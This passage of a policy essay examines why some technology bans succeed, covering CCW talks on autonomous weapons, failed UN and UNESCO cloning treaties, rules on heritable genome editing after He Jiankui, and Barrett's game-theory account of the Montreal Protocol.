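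| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

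Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions permitting negotiations of any kind. Under the final text of 21 November, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but whether it will be binding remains open. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favourably. States previously had no deadline and had not agreed to produce an instrument. But any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the instrument or a decision to make it binding.

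### Advice to the campaign

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They looked at how each campaign described the weapon, whom it recruited and lobbied, and which forum it chose. The new campaign did well at recruiting experts and informing governments. Rosert and Sauer argued that its weaknesses came from copying arguments and treaty designs that had suited simpler weapons.

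Landmines and lasers are recognisable objects that cause recognisable injuries, whereas autonomy is a function that an army can add to many existing weapons and switch on or off. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and autonomy produces no characteristic injury. Campaigners had also argued that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, a claim that better technology could overturn.

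Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that leaving a decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, which avoids the need to define a banned category. And they should stay in the CCW but press for majority decisions there, which they said the convention does not rule out.

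The third recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because the governments that benefit from the veto would have to give it up. Rosert and Sauer preferred it to leaving the forum because the campaign in 2020 had few supporting states and no government willing to lead, as Canada and Norway had done. Support has grown since then, which has weakened the first reason. They studied two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, so they could identify what the successes had in common but not which features had mattered most, a limit they partly acknowledge.

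### The dispute over the laser precedent

The laser protocol shows that a consensus forum can ban a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presented the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons. Governments had acted before armies fielded the lasers, partly because they expected the weapons to spread. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 thought that rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The ban did not cover lasers for other purposes, and Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise exempt self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. It called for a negotiating mandate in December 2016 and a protocol one or two years later.

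Crootof replied that cluster munitions and autonomous weapons had little in common. Of the twelve traits that favour a ban, autonomous weapons clearly had only one, an active campaign. Some were already in service, and they could do things that no other weapon could, such as reacting faster than any human or operating where a person would die. States also disagreed about which weapons counted as autonomous, so they could not know what a ban would require them to give up.

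Human Rights Watch had conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it thought this made a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not answer Crootof's point about whether states would agree to one. Ten years after the date Human Rights Watch proposed for a mandate to negotiate a ban, the CCW still has none, so Crootof's forecast has held up better.

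The forecast does not settle whether the weapon or the forum is to blame. Crootof preferred a new framework convention with separate protocols, but accepted an expert group within the CCW as a second choice. States created that group, and vetoes blocked its progress. One would expect it to fail if the weapons are too valuable to give up, but also if a few states can overrule the rest.

### Which bans the consensus rule slows

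The CCW's full record helps to separate the two explanations. The column on costs is a judgement based on the histories of these talks.

| Subject | Cost to the least willing states | Result in the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | Almost none | **Ban on use** |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | High for a full ban | Limits on use near civilians |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, after negotiators narrowed the text | **Ban on use and transfer** |
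| Anti-personnel mines, 1996 | High for a full ban | Restrictions; ban agreed elsewhere |
| Explosive remnants, 2003 | Low, with no limits on weapons | Duties to clear and assist |
| Anti-vehicle mines, 2006 | Moderate | None |
| Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2011 | High for a full ban | None; ban agreed elsewhere |
| Incendiary weapons, revision | Low to moderate | None |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Potentially very high | Mandate for an instrument of uncertain force |

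Rosert and Sauer call the laser protocol the only weapon ban negotiated in the CCW. The 1980 protocol on undetectable fragments is arguably another, although states adopted it together with the convention itself. Either way, the forum has completely banned only weapons that no army relied on. The effect of the consensus rule therefore depends on how much states value the weapon. Its value to the single most reluctant state can decide the result under consensus, while its value to a few states need not matter much in a forum that decides by majority.

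Even supporters of the laser ban had to wait for the United States. If the Pentagon had not changed its policy in 1995, they could have waited for years or left the forum to write a treaty without the United States.

The incendiary weapons protocol fits this pattern less neatly. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to burn people or set fire to objects, so it leaves out white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke, which cause the same severe burns. Its rules are also weaker for incendiary weapons fired from the ground than for those dropped from aircraft. Human Rights Watch and a number of governments have sought to close both gaps for more than a decade. At the review conference of December 2021, Russia blocked a proposal just to hold informal consultations. Such talks would have demanded little of Russia, but a government may stop a discussion because of where it could lead.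 Requiring consensus can therefore delay modest measures as well as demanding ones, especially when no campaign makes obstruction embarrassing.

Cluster munitions remain the best evidence that the forum itself has an effect, since the weapon was the same in Geneva and Dublin. But leaving the CCW worked because supporters were willing to start without the largest military powers. A state that gave up its cluster munitions removed a danger to civilians wherever it might have fought, and the treaty also organised clearance and help for survivors. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have had enough votes for some time to start negotiations elsewhere, but they have mostly stayed in Geneva. Many of them have no such weapons to give up, and a treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the countries developing them.

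## The view that a disputed boundary stalls a ban: human cloning and germline editing

The UN talks of 2001 to 2005 on a human cloning treaty failed because governments could not agree whether to ban cloning embryos for research. Every UN member opposed cloning to produce a child, and no state had a veto over the treaty.

*The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how states deadlocked over a cloning ban. Some feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply that research cloning was acceptable, while states that wanted to keep research cloning could not support a ban on both. On this view, near-universal disapproval of a practice does not produce a treaty if governments can't agree how far the ban should extend.

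The argument depends on whether each side prefers a flawed treaty to none. A narrow ban would have passed easily if supporters of a total ban had seen it as a useful first step. If they thought it worse than nothing, they would vote against it even though it prohibited what they most opposed. Negotiators saved the laser protocol by narrowing it, but that only works when those who want a broader rule will accept a narrower one.

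### How the two techniques work

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's DNA. They then prompt the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The Roslin Institute in Scotland made Dolly this way from an adult sheep's udder cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

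Reproductive cloning and research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, begin with the same steps. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a womb. In research cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and then take out its stem cells, which destroys it. Stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and these would match the person who supplied the nucleus, so doctors hoped to use them for transplants. People who regard an early embryo as a human life see research cloning as creating a human being in order to destroy it.

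Germline editing changes DNA rather than copying a person. The usual tool is CRISPR, which uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell disables or alters the gene as it repairs the cut. Doctors already treat some patients by editing blood cells or other tissue, and those patients don't pass the changes on to their children. But an edit to an early embryo can reach every part of the body, including the cells that become eggs or sperm.

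Scientists who edit an embryo's genes cannot yet be sure that they have changed only the intended gene, or that they have changed it in every cell. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that checking is hard because a sample of cells may not represent the rest of the embryo, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

### Europe leaves the line undrawn

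*Cloning*, a chronology for the US Congress (Wright, 2003), dates the news of Dolly to 23 February 1997. By November the Council of Europe had adopted a protocol against any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Protocol on human cloning*. Nineteen states signed it on 12 January 1998, the day it opened for signature.

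European governments were already divided over embryo research, so the protocol's drafters let each country decide what "human being" meant. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to cover only people who had been born, which left room for research cloning. Countries that gave the embryo more protection could read the same words as a ban on research cloning too.

This approach produced a text in less than nine months, but it didn't remove the disagreement. A state could join the protocol only if it had signed the Oviedo Convention, which forbids the creation of embryos for research. A minister told the UK Parliament in 1998 that Britain allowed such research and was still consulting on those provisions. Germany, by contrast, stayed out of the convention because many German critics thought its protections too weak. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention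 for the Protection of Human Rights* lists nine states that have signed the cloning protocol without ratifying it, including France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

National parliaments could move much faster. British officials said in 1998 that existing law prohibited reproductive cloning, but in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Within three weeks, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The Act did not ban research cloning, which Britain had explicitly permitted under licence earlier that year.

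More than thirty other countries had banned all human cloning by 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015), part of a report by opponents of cloning. Each country could set its own boundary without persuading the others.

### The UN talks, 2001 to 2005

France and Germany had limited their proposal to reproductive cloning, which everyone already opposed. A committee open to all states met in February 2002 and heard from five experts in genetics and bioethics before discussing what a treaty should cover. By autumn 2002, governments had two competing proposals and put off choosing between them for a year.

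Both sides proposed new drafts in 2003. Costa Rica's would have prohibited all human cloning, and its 45 original sponsors included the United States, Italy, Spain, Nigeria and the Philippines. Belgium's would have required states to ban reproductive cloning but let them choose whether to control other forms by a ban, a moratorium or regulation. Its 14 sponsors included Britain, China, Japan, Brazil and South Africa.

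A country could have joined the treaty Belgium drafted and still banned both reproductive and research cloning at home. Supporters of the total ban rejected the draft anyway, which suggests that they cared about what a UN treaty would legitimise in other countries as well as about their own laws.

Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, then proposed a two-year delay, saying that the organisation took no side between the drafts and wanted time to find a consensus. The proposal passed by one vote on 6 November 2003. United Nations records show that all 14 sponsors of Belgium's draft voted for delay, as did France and Germany, which had called the matter urgent two years earlier. The Belgian delegate argued that a vote on either draft would be divisive. The sponsors may also have feared losing, since most of the 79 votes against delay came from states that favoured a total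 ban. The Washington Times (2003) quoted a complaint that opponents of a total ban had won by a procedural manoeuvre.

Supporters of the total ban planned to force another vote in the full Assembly that December. Delegates avoided the vote at the last minute by agreeing to revisit the subject in a year, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*. In November 2004 they gave up on a treaty for the time being and turned to a non-binding declaration that Italy had drafted.

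The declaration asked governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and the protection of human life. Vague wording had helped the Council of Europe, but it did not produce agreement at the UN. The United States read the text as a call to ban all cloning. Russia voted for it in committee but hoped states would leave room for research cloning. Britain voted against it because others could interpret it as a total ban. A Belgian amendment to replace the paragraph on cloning failed 52 to 55, and the committee then approved the declaration 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions.

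The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises how governments explained their votes in the committee in February 2005. The table compares some of those explanations with the countries' own laws. Each country in the table voted the same way in the full Assembly in March as it had in the committee.

| Country | Its own law on research cloning | Vote on the declaration | Reason given |
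|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban | For | Nobody should create a human life in order to destroy it |
| Germany | Banned | For | Supported the text, but regretted the lack of consensus |
| France | Banned | **Against** | Others could read the text as a ban on research cloning |
| Canada | Banned | **Against** | The text strayed into reproductive rights |
| Norway | Banned | **Against** | A non-binding declaration had no merit |
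| United Kingdom | Allowed under licence | Against | Each country should decide for itself |

France, Canada and Norway all voted against a call to ban research cloning, although they had already banned it themselves. The United States voted for the call, although it had failed to pass such a ban at home. The vote therefore did not simply divide countries that wanted research cloning from those that did not. Singapore's delegate said that states should not impose their values on one another, so part of the dispute was about who should decide what to ban.

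France and Germany had launched the initiative but voted on opposite sides. The German delegate pointed out that fewer than half of the UN's members had supported the declaration.

### A second attempt at UNESCO

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reopened the question of a treaty in 2008. A working group set up by its International Bioethics Committee, a body of independent experts, recommended one that year, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that the American delegation was perplexed to see the idea revived. Germany and Brazil also opposed a new treaty, although Germany had asked for one in 2001.

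In 2011 the working group proposed a seemingly obvious compromise: an international ban or moratorium on reproductive cloning, with research cloning left to national law. The experts did not adopt it. Some thought progress was impossible while states remained divided, and the committee's chairman said the status of the early embryo would always prevent consensus. But other members had begun to doubt the ethical case against reproductive cloning itself, so the old agreement on the core of the ban was weaker than it had appeared, at least among the experts.

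By 2015 both the experts and a committee of government representatives again supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but Langlois found no practical progress towards one. The disputed boundary is therefore a less complete explanation for the missing treaty, which governments also had little urgent reason to finish.

### Why the United States has no federal cloning ban

Congress had the same argument as the UN. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March 1997 and asked for a law, but his order did not affect privately funded work. In January 1998 the physicist Richard Seed said on national radio that he would open a cloning clinic and that four couples had volunteered. Members of Congress then introduced rival bills.

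Republican leaders in the Senate proposed banning the creation of cloned embryos for any purpose, while the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed banning only reproductive cloning. In February 1998 the Republican bill's supporters needed 60 votes to end debate and got 42. Kennedy told the Senate there was no need to hurry, because human cloning "cannot be done yet".

The biotechnology industry opposed the Republican bill and officially supported the Democratic one. After the Republican bill failed, however, the industry made no effort to pass the Democratic one, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The center, which campaigns for limits on genetic technologies, blames the deadlock on the strength of the industry's lobby and the politics of abortion. Companies that wanted research cloning to stay legal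 had nothing to gain from a compromise if existing law already allowed it.

Opponents of abortion had their own reasons to consider a narrow ban worse than no ban. If a law let scientists create cloned embryos but forbade implanting them, the embryos could only be frozen or destroyed. Critics called such proposals "clone-and-kill" bills. They also argued that a partial ban would be impossible to enforce, since officials could hardly monitor what happened to every embryo in a laboratory.

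The House of Representatives passed a total ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001, and again by 241 to 155 in February 2003. It rejected a narrower substitute in 2003 by 174 to 231. President Bush supported a total ban, while 40 Nobel laureates opposed the Senate version to protect medical research. The Senate never voted on either bill. Sponsors of the total ban explored a temporary moratorium in June 2002, but that didn't break the deadlock. In 2007, the House rejected a narrow ban by 204 to 213.

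The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has claimed since 1998 that nobody may attempt reproductive cloning without its permission. It can refuse permission on safety grounds but has no power to refuse on moral grounds. As of 2015, seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only reproductive cloning, while more than half had no law on the subject.

### Germline editing before the first births

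European governments agreed to ban germline editing in the 1997 Oviedo Convention, before anyone could do it reliably. The convention's rule against changing the genes of descendants makes no exception for preventing disease. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed the rule in 2022 and decided not to seek an amendment.

Elsewhere the question stayed largely theoretical until April 2015, when a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported that it had used CRISPR on human embryos. The team had chosen embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers' closing statement supported laboratory research but said that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was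 "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use.

The statement put off the main dispute, which was whether to allow heritable editing once it was safe. People who thought it was always wrong could accept the statement, and so could people who hoped to begin in ten years. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases if parents had no reasonable alternative.

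The United States in effect banned heritable editing that same December, when Congress added a clause to the annual budget forbidding the FDA to consider any application for a trial involving an embryo with a heritable genetic change. No such trial can lawfully start without FDA review. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee soon put it back.

Congress restricted germline editing eight months after the Chinese experiment, whereas it had spent a decade failing to pass a law on cloning, which raised a similar dispute about embryos. The budget clause on germline editing did not need a separate vote. It also did not forbid privately funded laboratory research, so neither side had to settle whether scientists could edit embryos and then destroy them. But the clause lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget.

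### He Jiankui and the call for a moratorium

In November 2018, days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, because people with a natural variant of it resist the most common strains of HIV. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus. The edits failed to reproduce the natural variant, and there is no proof they protect the children. Scientists condemned the work as reckless, partly because CRISPR was so new, according to NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025).

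Chinese ministry guidelines issued in 2003 already prohibited such pregnancies but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

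In March 2019, between the announcement and the trial, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the developers of CRISPR. They asked governments to promise not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow them if it gave public notice, consulted others and found broad agreement among its own people. The proposal did not cover laboratory research.

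"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (2019) proposed one designed to avoid the dispute that had sunk the cloning treaty. The moratorium exempted research and did not require anyone to decide whether heritable editing was wrong in principle. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, still objected that the word "moratorium" implied rigid rules in a field where knowledge was changing quickly. Jennifer Doudna, a developer of CRISPR, argued later in 2019 that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to write regulations. Others preferred to define the conditions for a first acceptable use. These critics all opposed He Jiankui's experiment. No group of governments took up the proposal.

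The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee soon after He's announcement. In July 2021 the committee published a framework for governing human genome editing, with advice on registering research, reporting misconduct and dealing with scientists who move to countries with weak rules. The framework offered governments questions, standards and example cases for building their own systems. The committee did not propose a treaty, and its recommendations are not binding.

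### What national laws prohibit

Motoko Araki and Tetsuya Ishii (2014) examined 39 countries and found that 29 prohibited germline modification, 25 by law and four through guidelines. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found that 96 had relevant policies. Seventy-five prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, although five of those allowed exceptions. The researchers found no country that explicitly permitted it.

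Governments differed much more about research. In the same survey, 23 countries prohibited editing embryos in the laboratory, 11 explicitly permitted it, and most had no specific policy. The pattern resembles the cloning votes, with broad disapproval of pregnancies and disagreement about embryos that are never implanted.

The figure of 75 overstates the number of binding bans, because Baylis and colleagues also counted guidelines and codes of practice. A similar survey before 2018 would have listed China among the countries that prohibited heritable editing, but its nonbinding prohibition did not stop the scientist He Jiankui.

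### Companies and new proposals, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They included the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the industry's main trade association. Their members sell or develop treatments for existing patients, so a scandal over edited babies could hurt them, and members would lose little by waiting.

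Three months later Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, launched a company called Manhattan Project. It was the first to announce that it wanted to produce gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Two other startups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had similar ambitions. Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. Undark (2026) reported that Tie's company shut down in March 2026 after what she called "co-founder conflict", and that she then founded Origin Genomics in New York. The new company intends to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases.

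*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics as trying to prove that its technology's benefits outweigh the risks. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a possible way round the federal restrictions. These laws let patients use some treatments that the FDA has not approved, but usually only after the treatment has passed an initial safety trial. The budget clause prevents the FDA from authorising such a trial for edited embryos.

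The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used base editing on human embryos. This newer method changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, and often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR. The researchers edited the embryos at the single-cell stage, which should make it easier to change every later cell.

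South Africa came closest to loosening its rules. Its national council on health research ethics included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, which critics read as opening the way to the practice. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. It says that neither the guidelines nor the country's health law ever authorised heritable editing as a treatment. At a national meeting in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should extend to editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. The meeting reached no decision. According to Wits University, no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing.

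### Low demand, technical failure and professional norms

The boundary dispute explains why the UN did not produce a cloning treaty, but not why there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child almost thirty years after Dolly. Law is only part of the reason, because many countries and more than half of American states had no specific ban for years.

Technical failure deterred some attempts. In 2001 the American company Advanced Cell Technology put new nuclei into 19 human eggs. Seven began to divide, and the most advanced embryo reached only six cells. It took until 2013 for a team in Oregon to obtain the first stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly, but they had transferred 79 embryos to produce two surviving infants. Anyone who tried this with people could expect many miscarriages and perhaps seriously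 ill babies.

Few people seem to have wanted a cloned child enough to face those risks. Infertile couples could instead use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm. A religious group called the Raelians said in December 2002 that its company had produced a cloned baby, but it never supplied evidence. The effects of low demand and poor technology are hard to separate, since better results might have attracted more customers.

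Demand for research cloning also fell after scientists learned in 2007 to turn human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without making an embryo. If governments had been arguing only about medical benefits, a treaty should then have become easier to agree on, but UNESCO's efforts, which began the next year, still failed. That failure is consistent with a dispute about the moral status of embryos, but also with a loss of interest.

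Low demand is a plausible explanation for germline editing too. Many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene for cystic fibrosis, about three in four embryos will not develop the disease. Editing would offer something new mainly to the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a condition, such as two parents who both have cystic fibrosis. Companies may expect a wider market for reducing common diseases or enhancing traits, but these diseases and traits depend on many genes, and nobody yet knows which combination to edit.

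Professional norms have a mixed record. He Jiankui lost his university post, and most scientists shunned him. But several American researchers had known about his plans and neither stopped him nor warned the public. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. Norms can also weaken. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2026 describes scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are afraid to say so.

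The recent startups help to separate these explanations. Many of the same countries prohibit both reproductive cloning and heritable editing, yet investors have backed editing and shown no comparable interest in cloning. Expected demand and better tools seem to explain the difference, since the law did not change in the startups' favour. But the law still affects what the companies do. They can do laboratory research under existing American rules, and Tie has looked for a legal route to pregnancies.

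The boundary argument is more speculative for germline editing than for cloning. No government has opened treaty talks on the subject, so no vote shows which disagreement would have blocked them. The failure of the cloning treaty may have discouraged governments from trying. They may also have thought that national laws were enough while only one scientist was known to have broken the norm.

### Whether this restraint counts as a quick ban

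Some of these rules were quick bans. Britain's 2001 law took less than three weeks, and the European protocol was adopted less than nine months after the news of Dolly. Both bind the people or states they cover. China's criminal law on edited embryos is also binding, although it came only after three children had been born from such embryos.

Much of the worldwide restraint rests on guidelines, poor technology and a shortage of willing parents rather than on law. Counting it as a ban would credit governments with preventing pregnancies that nobody had tried to start, and would hide the places where a scientist could still work without clearly breaking a law. UNESCO's working group wanted a treaty mainly because many developing countries had no rules of their own on cloning.

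Governments tried and failed to negotiate a global ban on human cloning, and they never started negotiating one on germline editing. A treaty would not have closed every gap, because states could have declined to join, but it would have required its members to pass laws before anyone attempted the banned procedures. China passed such a law only after He Jiankui had gone to prison.

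## Did substitutes come before the rules or because of them?

Governments gave up little by banning human cloning and blinding lasers, because few people wanted a cloned child and few officers wanted the lasers. CFCs were harder to give up because whole industries used them every day. If good replacements already existed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol was another ban that required little sacrifice, and perhaps states ban only what they can already do without. But if companies developed the replacements because of the protocol, a ban can make a technology easier to give up, and governments need not wait for a substitute before they negotiate.

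### Why a large treaty may achieve little

The economist Scott Barrett supplied a theory for the first view in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out a simple version that needs little more than arithmetic.

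Suppose ten identical countries all emit a harmful gas. When one country cuts its emissions, all ten gain 1, including the one that made the cut, but cutting costs that country 2.5. A country acting alone would lose 1.5, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If all ten cut, each gains 10 at a cost of 2.5 and is 7.5 better off.

An agreement among all ten would not last. A country that left would save 2.5 and lose only the 1 it got from its own cut, so its gain would rise from 7.5 to 9. The other nine could threaten to stop cutting too, but the threat would not be credible, because each of them still gains 6.5 by continuing to cut. Barrett assumes that governments can always renegotiate, so they will not carry out a punishment that leaves them all worse off.

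Countries keep leaving until three members remain. Each then gains 3 and pays 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one more left, the last two would each gain 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they would stop cutting and the country that left would get nothing. Outsiders have no reason to join either, because they gain 3 for free, while a fourth member would gain 4 and pay 2.5, for a net gain of 1.5. In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of a cut's cost to the benefit it brings each country.

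If the cost rises to 9.5, nine countries cutting together would each lose 0.5, so they would stop cutting if the tenth left. All ten therefore join, but each gains only 0.5. The table also includes a third case, in which a country's own cut benefits it more than it costs.

| Cost of cutting | Who cuts | Gain to each country that cuts | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
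| 0.5 | All ten, even without a treaty | 9.5 | No outsiders | 9.5 |
| 2.5 | Three treaty members | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 9.5 | All ten, under a treaty | 0.5 | No outsiders | 0.5 |

Every country cuts in the top and bottom rows, but a treaty adds little in either, because countries would have acted anyway or because acting is barely worth the cost. Barrett puts the ozone treaty close to the top row. He argues that the benefits of banning CFCs were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had followed.

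The numbers depend on the assumptions. In a version of the model reproduced by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, costs rise steeply as a country cuts more. The stable treaty again has three members out of ten, and it raises the countries' combined gain from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. With other cost and benefit curves, the stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. Harstad (2024) reports in *On International Cooperation* that a common version of the model allows at most three members, but that coalitions can grow larger once countries also invest in technology and choose how long a treaty lasts.

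### How trade restrictions change the result

The Montreal Protocol avoided getting stuck at three members partly because it limited trade with countries that stayed out. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models this kind of link between trade and membership, and its reasoning also applies to the ten countries.

Suppose that cutting costs 2.5 again, that each country earns 0.5 from trading with each of the others, and that treaty members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If all ten countries belong, one that leaves still saves a net 1.5 but loses 4.5 in trade with the other nine. Each country therefore stays and keeps the full 7.5.

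The same penalty also deters countries from joining too early. The first member would pay the net 1.5 and lose all its trade, so a treaty with no members is stable too. If there were six members and three other outsiders, a country would earn 3 from trade by joining and 1.5 by staying out. The difference equals the net cost of joining, so the country would be indifferent. Once there are seven members, every remaining country wants to join.

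A treaty can get past this point by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on German students, who played for small sums in groups of five. In one version, trade was worth relatively little and any single player could impose the link. All 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half cooperated. When four of the five players had to commit first, three-quarters of the groups tried the link and succeeded.

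Countries outside a treaty may not believe its members' threat to restrict trade, because restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) explains that the threat was believable for CFCs because production would otherwise have moved outside the treaty, which gave members their own reasons to restrict trade. The restrictions could draw in later members, but the first members still had to think they could afford to cut CFCs.

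### Were the replacements ready in 1987?

Many writers have said that the Montreal Protocol was possible because replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals already existed. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so a treaty was largely in their interest. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) quotes a 2002 New York Times statement that substitutes had been "readily available".

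The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. makes the most specific case that substitutes came first, arguing in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (Pielke 2012) that innovation preceded the ozone treaty. His longer essay for Dialogue Earth, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, points out that DuPont identified the chemical HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Pielke accepts that the threat of regulation encouraged the search, but he thinks DuPont saw a business opportunity in regulation only because it had alternatives to sell.

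Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, says the belief that substitutes were ready is simply wrong. In an account published by the environmental magazine Grist, he agrees that any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen plausible replacements soon after 1974. Companies then spent a few years checking that they could make these chemicals and measuring some of their properties. In 1979 DuPont reported that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. The threat of broad regulation faded soon afterwards, and within a year DuPont and the other producers had stopped the work.

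At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont repeated its 1979 assessment of substitutes for CFCs, since it had done no more research. In 1979 most people had taken the assessment to mean that replacing CFCs would be very hard. This time, with some help from environmental groups and EPA officials, they took it to mean that a few more years of work and a higher price would probably be enough. According to Parson, companies made the key advances from early 1988 onwards, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. These advances were many separate solutions for particular uses rather than a single great invention.

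Parson also traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough. It first appeared in print in 1993, in an article that repeated what executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, had said in interviews.

The 1980 patent does not contradict Parson's account, because a company that can make a chemical may still be far from selling it for refrigerators. Manufacturers also had to know whether it was toxic, how to produce it cheaply in bulk and whether it would work in existing machines. Pielke is right that the chemistry came first, but most of the knowledge customers needed came later.

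### Patents before and after the treaty

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the protocol had pushed industry in directions it had thought impossible two years earlier, but he relied on press reports. Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, was the first to test this statistically. She chose 14 chemicals that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from a scientific report of December 1988. She searched US patents and scientific articles for every name of each chemical and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

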